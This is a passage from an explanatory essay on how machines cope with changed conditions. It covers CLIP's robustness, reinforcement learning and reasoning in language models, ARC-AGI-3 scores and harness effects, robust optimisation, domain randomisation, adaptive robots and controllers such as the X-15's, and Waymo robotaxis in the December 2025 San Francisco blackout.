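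CLIP had a different and much larger training set than ordinary image classifiers, used captions instead of fixed labels, and was trained to match each picture with the right caption. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang and colleagues (2022) tried to determine which of these differences explained its large gain in robustness. They ruled out the captions, the training objective and the size of the training set. Replacing ImageNet pictures with YFCC, a collection of photographs from Flickr, changed robustness substantially. They concluded that the choice of training data matters most, and that captions help mainly by making a large training set easier to assemble.

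This agrees with the earlier finding that more data from the same source moves a model along the line. Getting above the line seems to require different data, though different data do not always help. Training first on ImageNet moved wildlife models to a different line but left satellite models on the same one. A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* still called the explanation of CLIP's robustness an open question.

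If Fang and colleagues are right, CLIP is robust because it was trained on a wide range of photographs. Those photographs probably included boats on dry land, so a picture from a boatyard falls within the conditions the model was trained on. CLIP's robustness would then be like that of a forest whose owner has planned for sparks in every corner.

### Does training on reward narrow a model?

Developers often train language models in two stages. First, a base model learns to predict text. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that earn a reward, such as those whose answers a program marks correct. This could narrow the range of approaches the model tries, because attempts that rarely earn a reward become less likely even if they would occasionally have solved a hard problem.

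Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for this narrowing in several model families and with several training algorithms. They gave each model k attempts at each problem in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when k was small, including with a single attempt, but the base models solved more when k was large.

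A hypothetical test with two problems shows how the order can reverse. The base model solves the easy problem in 20% of attempts and the hard one in 2%. Reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. If a model's chance of solving a problem is p in each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table gives the average of this chance over the two problems.

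| Attempts at each problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the lines of reasoning the trained models used. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities come from the base models and are limited by them. Distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of another, did add new patterns of reasoning.

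The base model resembles the desert plant that keeps some seeds dormant. It spreads its attempts across many approaches, which lowers its usual score but occasionally lets it solve a problem that the favoured approach cannot. Rewarding each correct attempt does not reward this variety, so optimising for that reward tends to remove it. This fits the weak claim about optimisation well.

How much this matters in practice depends on how people use the model. Someone who can check a hundred answers automatically may prefer the base model, while someone who asks once is much better off with the trained one. Some of the base models' successes on problems with short numerical answers may also be lucky guesses. The comparison measures variety on standard test problems, so it does not show which model would do better on unfamiliar ones.

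The ceiling may also depend on the training method. A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts will almost never earn a reward in a thousand tries, so it usually has nothing to learn from. A curriculum that starts with easier problems and moves to harder ones could raise the chance of success until rewards are common enough to help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such training can take a model beyond what its base model can do. The most convincing evidence would be success on problems that the base model can't solve even in a very large number of attempts.

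### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a more direct test of how AI systems handle unfamiliar situations. It consists of turn-based games that have no instructions and avoid language and outside knowledge. A player sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of allowed actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People who had never played the games solved all 135 of them.

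The score measures efficiency as well as success, so a system can complete a level and still score very low if it takes many more actions than a human. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the human standard for each game is the second-best of ten first-time players. On each level, the AI system's score is (human actions / AI actions)², with a maximum of 1. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human standard scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%.

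Scores rose quickly in 2026. These are results on games that ARC Prize has not published, using the same basic set-up for every model.

| Month | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at release | 0.51% (first published as 0.37%) |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI | 62.7% |

A model could score 62.7% by matching the human standard on about five-eighths of the levels and failing the rest, or by taking 26% more actions than the human standard on every level. (The real calculation is slightly more complicated because later levels count for more.) Either way, Astra did far better than the models of six months earlier in games it had to work out for itself.

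### Why the same model scored 99.9%

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9% for the same model on the same private set. The scores differ because the tests used different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what information carries over between requests. In the standard harness, only the notes the model saves carry over. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories.

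| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped a great deal in the standard harness but made almost no difference in the Provider Adapter. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. In the games it solved with both harnesses, Astra used about half as much text with the Provider Adapter. Much of the difficulty in the standard harness therefore seems to come from the model having to reconstruct what it had already worked out, which is more a problem of memory than of novelty.

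But the harness cannot explain the whole result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with retained reasoning and condensed histories, apparently on the public games, where its standard score was 13.3%. With similar features, Astra scored almost the maximum on the private games, so the newer model must also be much better at using those features.

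The 62.7% is the fairer figure for comparing Astra with models that ran in the standard harness. Constantin criticises the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% because the two scores came from different harnesses as well as different models. The 99.9% is a better guide to what Astra can do for a customer who uses the extra features. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test.

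An experiment with Duke University shows why that restriction matters. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This brittleness comes from the software around the model, which its builders had optimised for one environment.

Other harnesses may be more general. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened and use it to plan. They reported about 99% with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol, without changing any model's weights. These figures are for the public games, and ARC Prize has not verified them. When a game scored below 80, the researchers reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which can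 only raise the score. Still, the size of the gain suggests that the standard scores from July understated what those models could do with a better way of testing their ideas.

### Familiar games or better learning?

Scores on new games could be rising because training now covers more kinds of game, or because models have become better at learning the rules as they play. Keeping the test games private prevents models from memorising them, but developers can still train on similar games.

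Claude Opus 5 illustrates the difficulty. ARC Prize attributed its score on ARC-AGI-3 to stronger logical reasoning, and observed the model translating games into algebra. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the test's format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games that Guanghan Ning designed, the model's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored lower than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way.

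Opus 5 must have relied on what it already knew in that case, because a model cannot learn a game's rules by playing before it has made a move. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on data from the same genre of game, though he cannot tell from his test what data Anthropic used. Opus 5 may also have learned other rules by playing, so these results do not rule out better adaptation.

A model can also score well on tests of unfamiliar problems after quite narrow training. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with only 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on data from the ARC tests. It solved about 76% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, an older test in which each puzzle has a different rule, but only about 17% in the next test, ARC-AGI-2. Other systems also find ARC-AGI-2 harder, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the whole drop. Still, a high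 score on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles is not enough to show that a model, large or small, can cope with unfamiliar problems in general.

In a newer example from robotics, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% at controlling a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for the previous version. It also beat most AI systems built specifically for robots, which is evidence that breadth need not reduce performance. The model has reportedly improved even at robot tasks it was not explicitly trained to do, though its general training could have included descriptions or programs for similar tasks.

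Researchers could learn more from how a system's play changes during a game. A system that adapts should make exploratory moves and improve after seeing their effects, while one that recognises the game should play well from the start. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes recorded runs that include the models' reasoning, so researchers can look for where a model first states the correct rule. They could also build pairs of games that look the same but have different rules. If touching a key opens a door in one game and closes it in the other, a system that relies on familiarity will keep making the same mistake in one of them, while a system that adapts will change its plan after a few wasted moves.

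Removing a whole type of game from the training data would be a stricter test, as removing strong cyclones was for the weather model. Developers would have to train two otherwise identical systems, which would be very expensive at Astra's scale, but they could start with smaller ones. The result might not clearly support either explanation, because practice on many different games could teach a system how to explore a new one. To find out how far that skill extends, researchers would need to test the system on games increasingly unlike those in its training and see how quickly its advantage disappears.

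## How can a machine be prepared for changes nobody foresaw, and at what cost?

Designers can prepare a machine for changed conditions by hedging, by making it adaptive or by giving it a fallback. Hedging gives up some performance in advance. An adaptive machine changes its behaviour after conditions change. A machine with a fallback stops, switches to something simpler or requests human help. All three approaches rely on assumptions about what might change, and those assumptions can be wrong.

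### A budget for things going wrong

Robust optimisation, which picks the design whose worst result is best, can produce very cautious designs. If 200 quantities are uncertain, the worst case has all 200 at their worst values at once. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, let the designer set a limit, Γ (gamma), on how many quantities may go wrong at once. The design must then work whichever Γ quantities go wrong. If the original problem is linear, so is the protected one, and computers can solve very large linear problems.

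Their example is a knapsack. A packer chooses from 200 items and wants as much value as possible within a weight limit of 4,000. Each item has an estimated weight between 20 and 29, and its real weight may differ from the estimate by up to 10% in either direction. The packer must satisfy

estimated weight of the packed items + largest possible excess from any Γ of them ≤ 4,000.

A packer who trusts the estimates sets Γ to 0 and packs a value of 5,592, but the load then has about an even chance of being too heavy. Setting Γ to 200 removes that risk but lowers the value by 5.5%, to 5,283. Bertsimas and Sim found that setting Γ to about 37 lowers the value by only 1.54% and keeps the chance of exceeding the weight limit to at most 0.57%.

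This protection sacrifices little value because the packer leaves out the items worth least for their weight, and because independent errors tend to cancel. Some items are heavier than expected and others are lighter, so a reserve of roughly 100 units is enough. Guarding against every item being heavier than expected at once would take more than 360.

But the 0.57% holds only if the errors are independent. Suppose one faulty scale weighed all the items, and each is really 10% heavier than its estimate. The packed items then weigh about 4,290 instead of 3,900, which is too heavy, even though no single error is larger than the packer allowed for. A packer who set Γ to 200 would have been safe, but not if the items weighed 20% more than their estimates.

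### Practising in many simulated worlds

Robot builders often train controllers in simulation, where practice is fast and falls do no damage, but simulators never get friction, weight and delays exactly right. A controller can learn to depend on the simulator's errors. In domain randomisation, developers change these values at random between practice runs, so the controller has to work across a range of them. They usually reward the average result across these simulations rather than the worst result.

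Pagliuca and Nolfi (2018), in *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution*, apply the same idea to neural controllers that they evolve by mutation and selection. Testing each candidate in one random condition takes less computing than testing it in many, but it produces controllers that tolerate only limited variation. Candidates can also score well by luck if their test conditions are easy, so Pagliuca and Nolfi retest the best ones in new conditions before choosing a winner. A fairly small number of test conditions was enough to produce very robust controllers, and on a car-racing problem these beat the best human-designed controllers.

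*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (OpenAI, 2018) compares training with and without randomisation for a robot hand that turns a block to requested positions. With randomised training, the real hand managed a median of 13 turns in a row before it failed. Without it, the median was zero, although the controller had done well in its own simulation. To reach a similar level in simulation, the controller needed about 100 years of simulated practice with randomisation and about 3 years without. OpenAI ran many simulations in parallel, so the training took 50 hours with randomisation and an hour and a half without.

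Preparing a drone controller for varied conditions can require more training and also make it slower. Robin Ferede and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, trained controllers to race two quite different quadcopters. They varied the simulated drone's properties by 0%, 10%, 20% or 30%. The controller trained with no variation failed on the real drone, so some variation improved both speed and robustness there. Among the other controllers, more variation increased robustness but reduced speed. A single controller trained for both drones worked on each, though it was a little slower than the specialised ones.

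Neither robust optimisation nor domain randomisation guarantees good performance outside the range of conditions the designer chose, but a controller may still do well there. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI's researchers kept widening the range of simulated conditions as the controller improved. They then put a rubber glove on the real hand or tied two of its fingers together, neither of which was part of the training. The hand still made most of the moves, though less well than usual. The controller had practised for the equivalent of about 13,000 years and could solve the hardest scrambles only 20% of the time. It also had a memory, and the researchers found signs that it used recent events to adjust to current conditions, so its success with the altered hand was partly adaptation.

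### Searching for a new way to walk

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Antoine Cully and colleagues damaged a six-legged robot and let it find a new way to walk. Before damaging it, they used a computer simulation of the intact robot to search for many different gaits. The computer sorted the gaits by how much of the time each leg touched the ground and kept the fastest of each type. After two weeks and about 40 million simulated trials, they had stored about 13,000 gaits for the robot, each with a predicted speed.

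After the damage, the robot tries the gait with the highest predicted speed and measures how fast it moves. If the result is poor, the program lowers the prediction for that gait and for similar ones, without having to work out what is broken. For example, a gait that relies on a broken leg will do badly, and the robot can then skip most of the others that rely on the same leg. It next tries the gait that now has the highest prediction, and continues until one of the gaits it has tested reaches at least 90% of the best speed still predicted.

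Cully and colleagues tested a legged robot with five kinds of damage, including missing, broken and unpowered legs. The robot took less than two minutes to find a gait that worked. Its new gaits were three to seven times as fast as its standard gait was with the same damage. A robotic arm also recovered from 14 kinds of joint damage.

The repertoire is a kind of hedge, because Cully and colleagues had to generate thousands of gaits that an intact robot would never use. But storing them doesn't slow the intact robot, whereas a hedged drone is slower on every flight. The search fails if no stored gait works. The robot also has to survive the bad gaits it tries before finding a good one, and two minutes of stumbling might be dangerous on a cliff path, though it is harmless on a laboratory floor.

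Later robots need less help or less time. In *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (2018), Konstantinos Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues had a damaged six-legged robot learn while it walked between targets and avoided obstacles, without anyone carrying it back to the start. The four-legged robot in *RMA* (Ashish Kumar and colleagues, 2021) adjusts in a fraction of a second by estimating conditions such as slipperiness and load from how its body has just responded to its commands. For *LocoFormer* (2025), Min Liu, Deepak Pathak and Ananye Agarwal trained one controller on a huge variety of computer-generated robot bodies. The controller could then control real robots that it had not trained on, cope with failed motors and sometimes do better after learning from earlier falls.

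The two newer controllers combine adaptation with domain randomisation, since each learned to adapt by practising in varied simulations. They can respond to a change much faster than Cully's robot can, but mainly to the kinds of change their designers thought to simulate.

### When adaptation makes things worse

An adaptive controller can also turn a manageable problem into a fatal one. The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew from thick air to the edge of space, so the effect of its control surfaces varied enormously. The third X-15 had an adaptive system, Honeywell's MH-96, which didn't need altitude or speed data. It raised its gain, or how strongly it responded to errors, until the control surfaces just began to oscillate, then held the gain near that point. This gave the tightest control available at every altitude but left hardly any stability margin. It worked on dozens of flights.

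On 15 November 1967 an electrical disturbance affected the plane during its climb. The pilot, Michael Adams, probably misread an instrument, and the plane drifted off its heading and went into a spin at five times the speed of sound. He recovered from the spin at about 36 kilometres, but the plane was upside down and diving steeply. As the air thickened, the control surfaces became more powerful, so the adaptive system needed to reduce its gain. Instead, the system began a violent oscillation in pitch and its gain stayed too high. The plane broke up under forces of more than 15 times gravity, killing Adams. The adaptive system didn't cause the spin, but it removed his chance of recovering from the dive.

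In the early 1980s Charles Rohrs and colleagues, who included Gunter Stein, showed that the adaptive controllers of their own time had a related weakness, even though those controllers came with proofs of stability. The proofs assumed that the designer knew how many variables the machine had. In one of their examples, the designer believes that the machine's output y follows

rate of change of y = −y + 2u,

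where u is the control input. The controller applies u = a·r − k·y, where r is the command. The designer wants the output to follow rate of change of y = −3y + 3r, which requires k = 1 and a = 1.5. An adaptive controller is useful when nobody knows the machine's numbers in advance. It finds k by comparing the output with the desired output, y*, and changing k at a rate proportional to

(y − y*) × y.

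If y is positive and too high, k rises and pulls it down.

The real machine also has a fast lag that the designer left out. It barely affects slow movements, but it makes the loop unstable if k exceeds about 17. Since the correct value is 1, that looks like an enormous margin. Now suppose that the command is constant, the controller is working well, and the sensor adds a small ripple n, so the measured output is y* + n. The expression above becomes

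n × (y* + n) = n·y* + n².

The first term averages to zero because the ripple is as often positive as negative, but the second is never negative. The gain k therefore drifts upward for as long as the ripple lasts, and may eventually pass 17. Rohrs and colleagues found that a ripple of any frequency could do this, as could some commands.

Karl Åström replied in *Analysis of Rohrs counterexamples to adaptive control* (1983) that such drift depends on commands that give the controller too little information. A constant command shows only whether a and k are in the right proportion, so both can grow together without visible error. Commands that vary enough, at frequencies where the model is accurate, hold a and k near their correct values. Engineers also stop the adjustment when errors are small, pull the gains gently back towards a standard value, or cap them. In this example, a cap of 10 would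 keep k safely below 17, but the designer must know something about the missing lag to choose it. A cap also prevents the controller from adapting to a machine that needs a higher gain.

Every adaptive system contains a fixed rule for learning, and that rule depends on a model, as Kalman's filter does. This dependence is less of a problem for Cully's robot because it measures the speed of a whole gait, which is what its users care about. The MH-96 instead used the oscillation of the control surfaces to judge how much gain was safe.

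### Robotaxis in a blackout

Waymo's driverless taxis have a human fallback. When the software is uncertain, a car can stop and send a question to a remote worker. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars had instructions to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday. But sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it may go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

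According to Waymo's filing to the state regulator (2026), some lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal and the answers slowed down. Cars waiting at dark intersections added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service at about 5.55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not proceed without help. This count includes cars stuck in ordinary traffic as well as those at dark lights. Some news reports wrongly described the stops as more than 1,500 stranded cars. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

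Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, gave a different account at a hearing in March 2026. She said problems with the cars began almost immediately, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Emergency services had trouble reaching Waymo when they most needed it to move its cars. Carroll's staff called the company's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed the hotline, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

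KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that, at the time of the hearing, the reserve was 70 remote workers for about 3,000 cars across the country. This can be plenty on an ordinary day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 cars each need help once an hour, which makes about 13 requests a minute on average, and that the workers can answer 40 a minute. If the cars need help for unrelated reasons, requests will practically never reach 40 a minute.

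In a blackout, however, the same problem causes all the cars to send requests. If each moving car sends one every ten minutes, 800 cars make 80 requests a minute and a queue forms. It grows until 400 cars are standing still, each waiting about ten minutes for an answer, and the other 400 make only 40 requests a minute, the most that can be answered. Half the fleet has stopped, even though the reserve was three times the normal load. The two identical units on Ariane 5 failed together for much the same reason, and so would the knapsack whose items were all weighed on one faulty scale.

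Stopping is also a worse fallback when many cars do it, because hundreds of stationary taxis can block a city. According to an article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. A remote worker who deals with each car separately may not see that one has to move before another can. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the problem an "operational management failure".

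Waymo mainly reduced how often its cars ask remote workers for help. If it had doubled the number of workers instead, most of them would have had nothing to do on ordinary days. In the invented fleet, the workers could keep up if each car asked half as often. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the hearing that staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which lets the cars there cross dark intersections without asking (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). The company also gets an alert when questions about dark lights suddenly increase. KQED reports that Waymo has improved its staffing for major incidents too, although the company's representative couldn't say how many people it had added.

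This gives up some protection, because the human checks presumably prevented an occasional mistake and the cars will now make more of these decisions alone during a blackout. That trade-off seems reasonable when the checks can leave ambulances blocked, but Waymo has not published figures on how many mistakes the checks prevented.

The change also deals with only one cause of simultaneous stops. In July 2026, Waymo's cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco during the Independence Day holiday (Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, the company paused its service there after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm (Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Knowing where the power is off would not have helped with either. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to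 the federal road safety regulator, want rules for emergencies in general. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), he asks for proof that the cars could handle an earthquake, and she wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. More recovery crews and a hotline that doesn't depend on the same staff would help regardless of what had stopped the cars. California law has covered part of this since July 2026, requiring operators to let emergency services reach a person within 30 seconds.

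### When each strategy pays

The opening table lets us compare hedging with adaptation. Design A scores 100 in the usual environment and 0 in the other, while design B scores 80 and 70. Suppose a machine can switch between them but takes d days to notice and respond to each change. When the other environment arrives, the machine is still using A and loses 70 points a day for d days. When the usual one returns, it is still using B and loses 20 points a day for d days. It therefore loses 90d points in each round trip. A machine that hedges by always using B avoids these switching delays but gives up 20 points on every day in the usual environment.

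Adaptation is therefore better if the usual environment lasts more than 4.5 times as long as the delay, provided that each spell lasts longer than the delay. With a two-day delay, the usual spells must last more than nine days. If conditions change every week, the machine should stay with B. If they change twice a year, it should adapt, even if that takes two or three weeks.

This assumes that the machine can recover from a score of 0. If a score of 0 means a wreck, even a short spell with the wrong design could destroy the machine. Pagliuca and Nolfi write that built-in robustness is the only option when the environment changes too quickly, when nobody can monitor it closely enough, or when adapting takes too long. The X-15 broke up less than a minute after leaving its spin, so a two-minute search like that of Cully's robot would have been useless. Desert plants that keep some seeds dormant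 are in a similar position, because a seed that has germinated can't become dormant again when the rain fails.

A fallback suits changes that are too rare to justify either of the other approaches, as long as the machine can stop safely and not too many machines need help at once. A taxi can usually pull over, but an aircraft in a dive cannot. If a type of request becomes common, it is cheaper to build the answer into the machine, as Waymo has now done for blackouts, than to employ people to give it.

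Adaptation and fallback also can't start without a sign that something has changed. The weather models trained without strong cyclones gave no such sign when they underestimated Hurricane Lee. Nothing prompts a robotaxi to call for help if it mistakes a flooded street for a wet one. Only protection already in place can work against changes like these, and it has to work whatever the cause, as smaller blocks of trees do in a forest. A car that slows down whenever it can't see the road surface may avoid trouble with floods, oil and broken glass without recognising any of them, but it will also be slower on many wet days when the road is safe.
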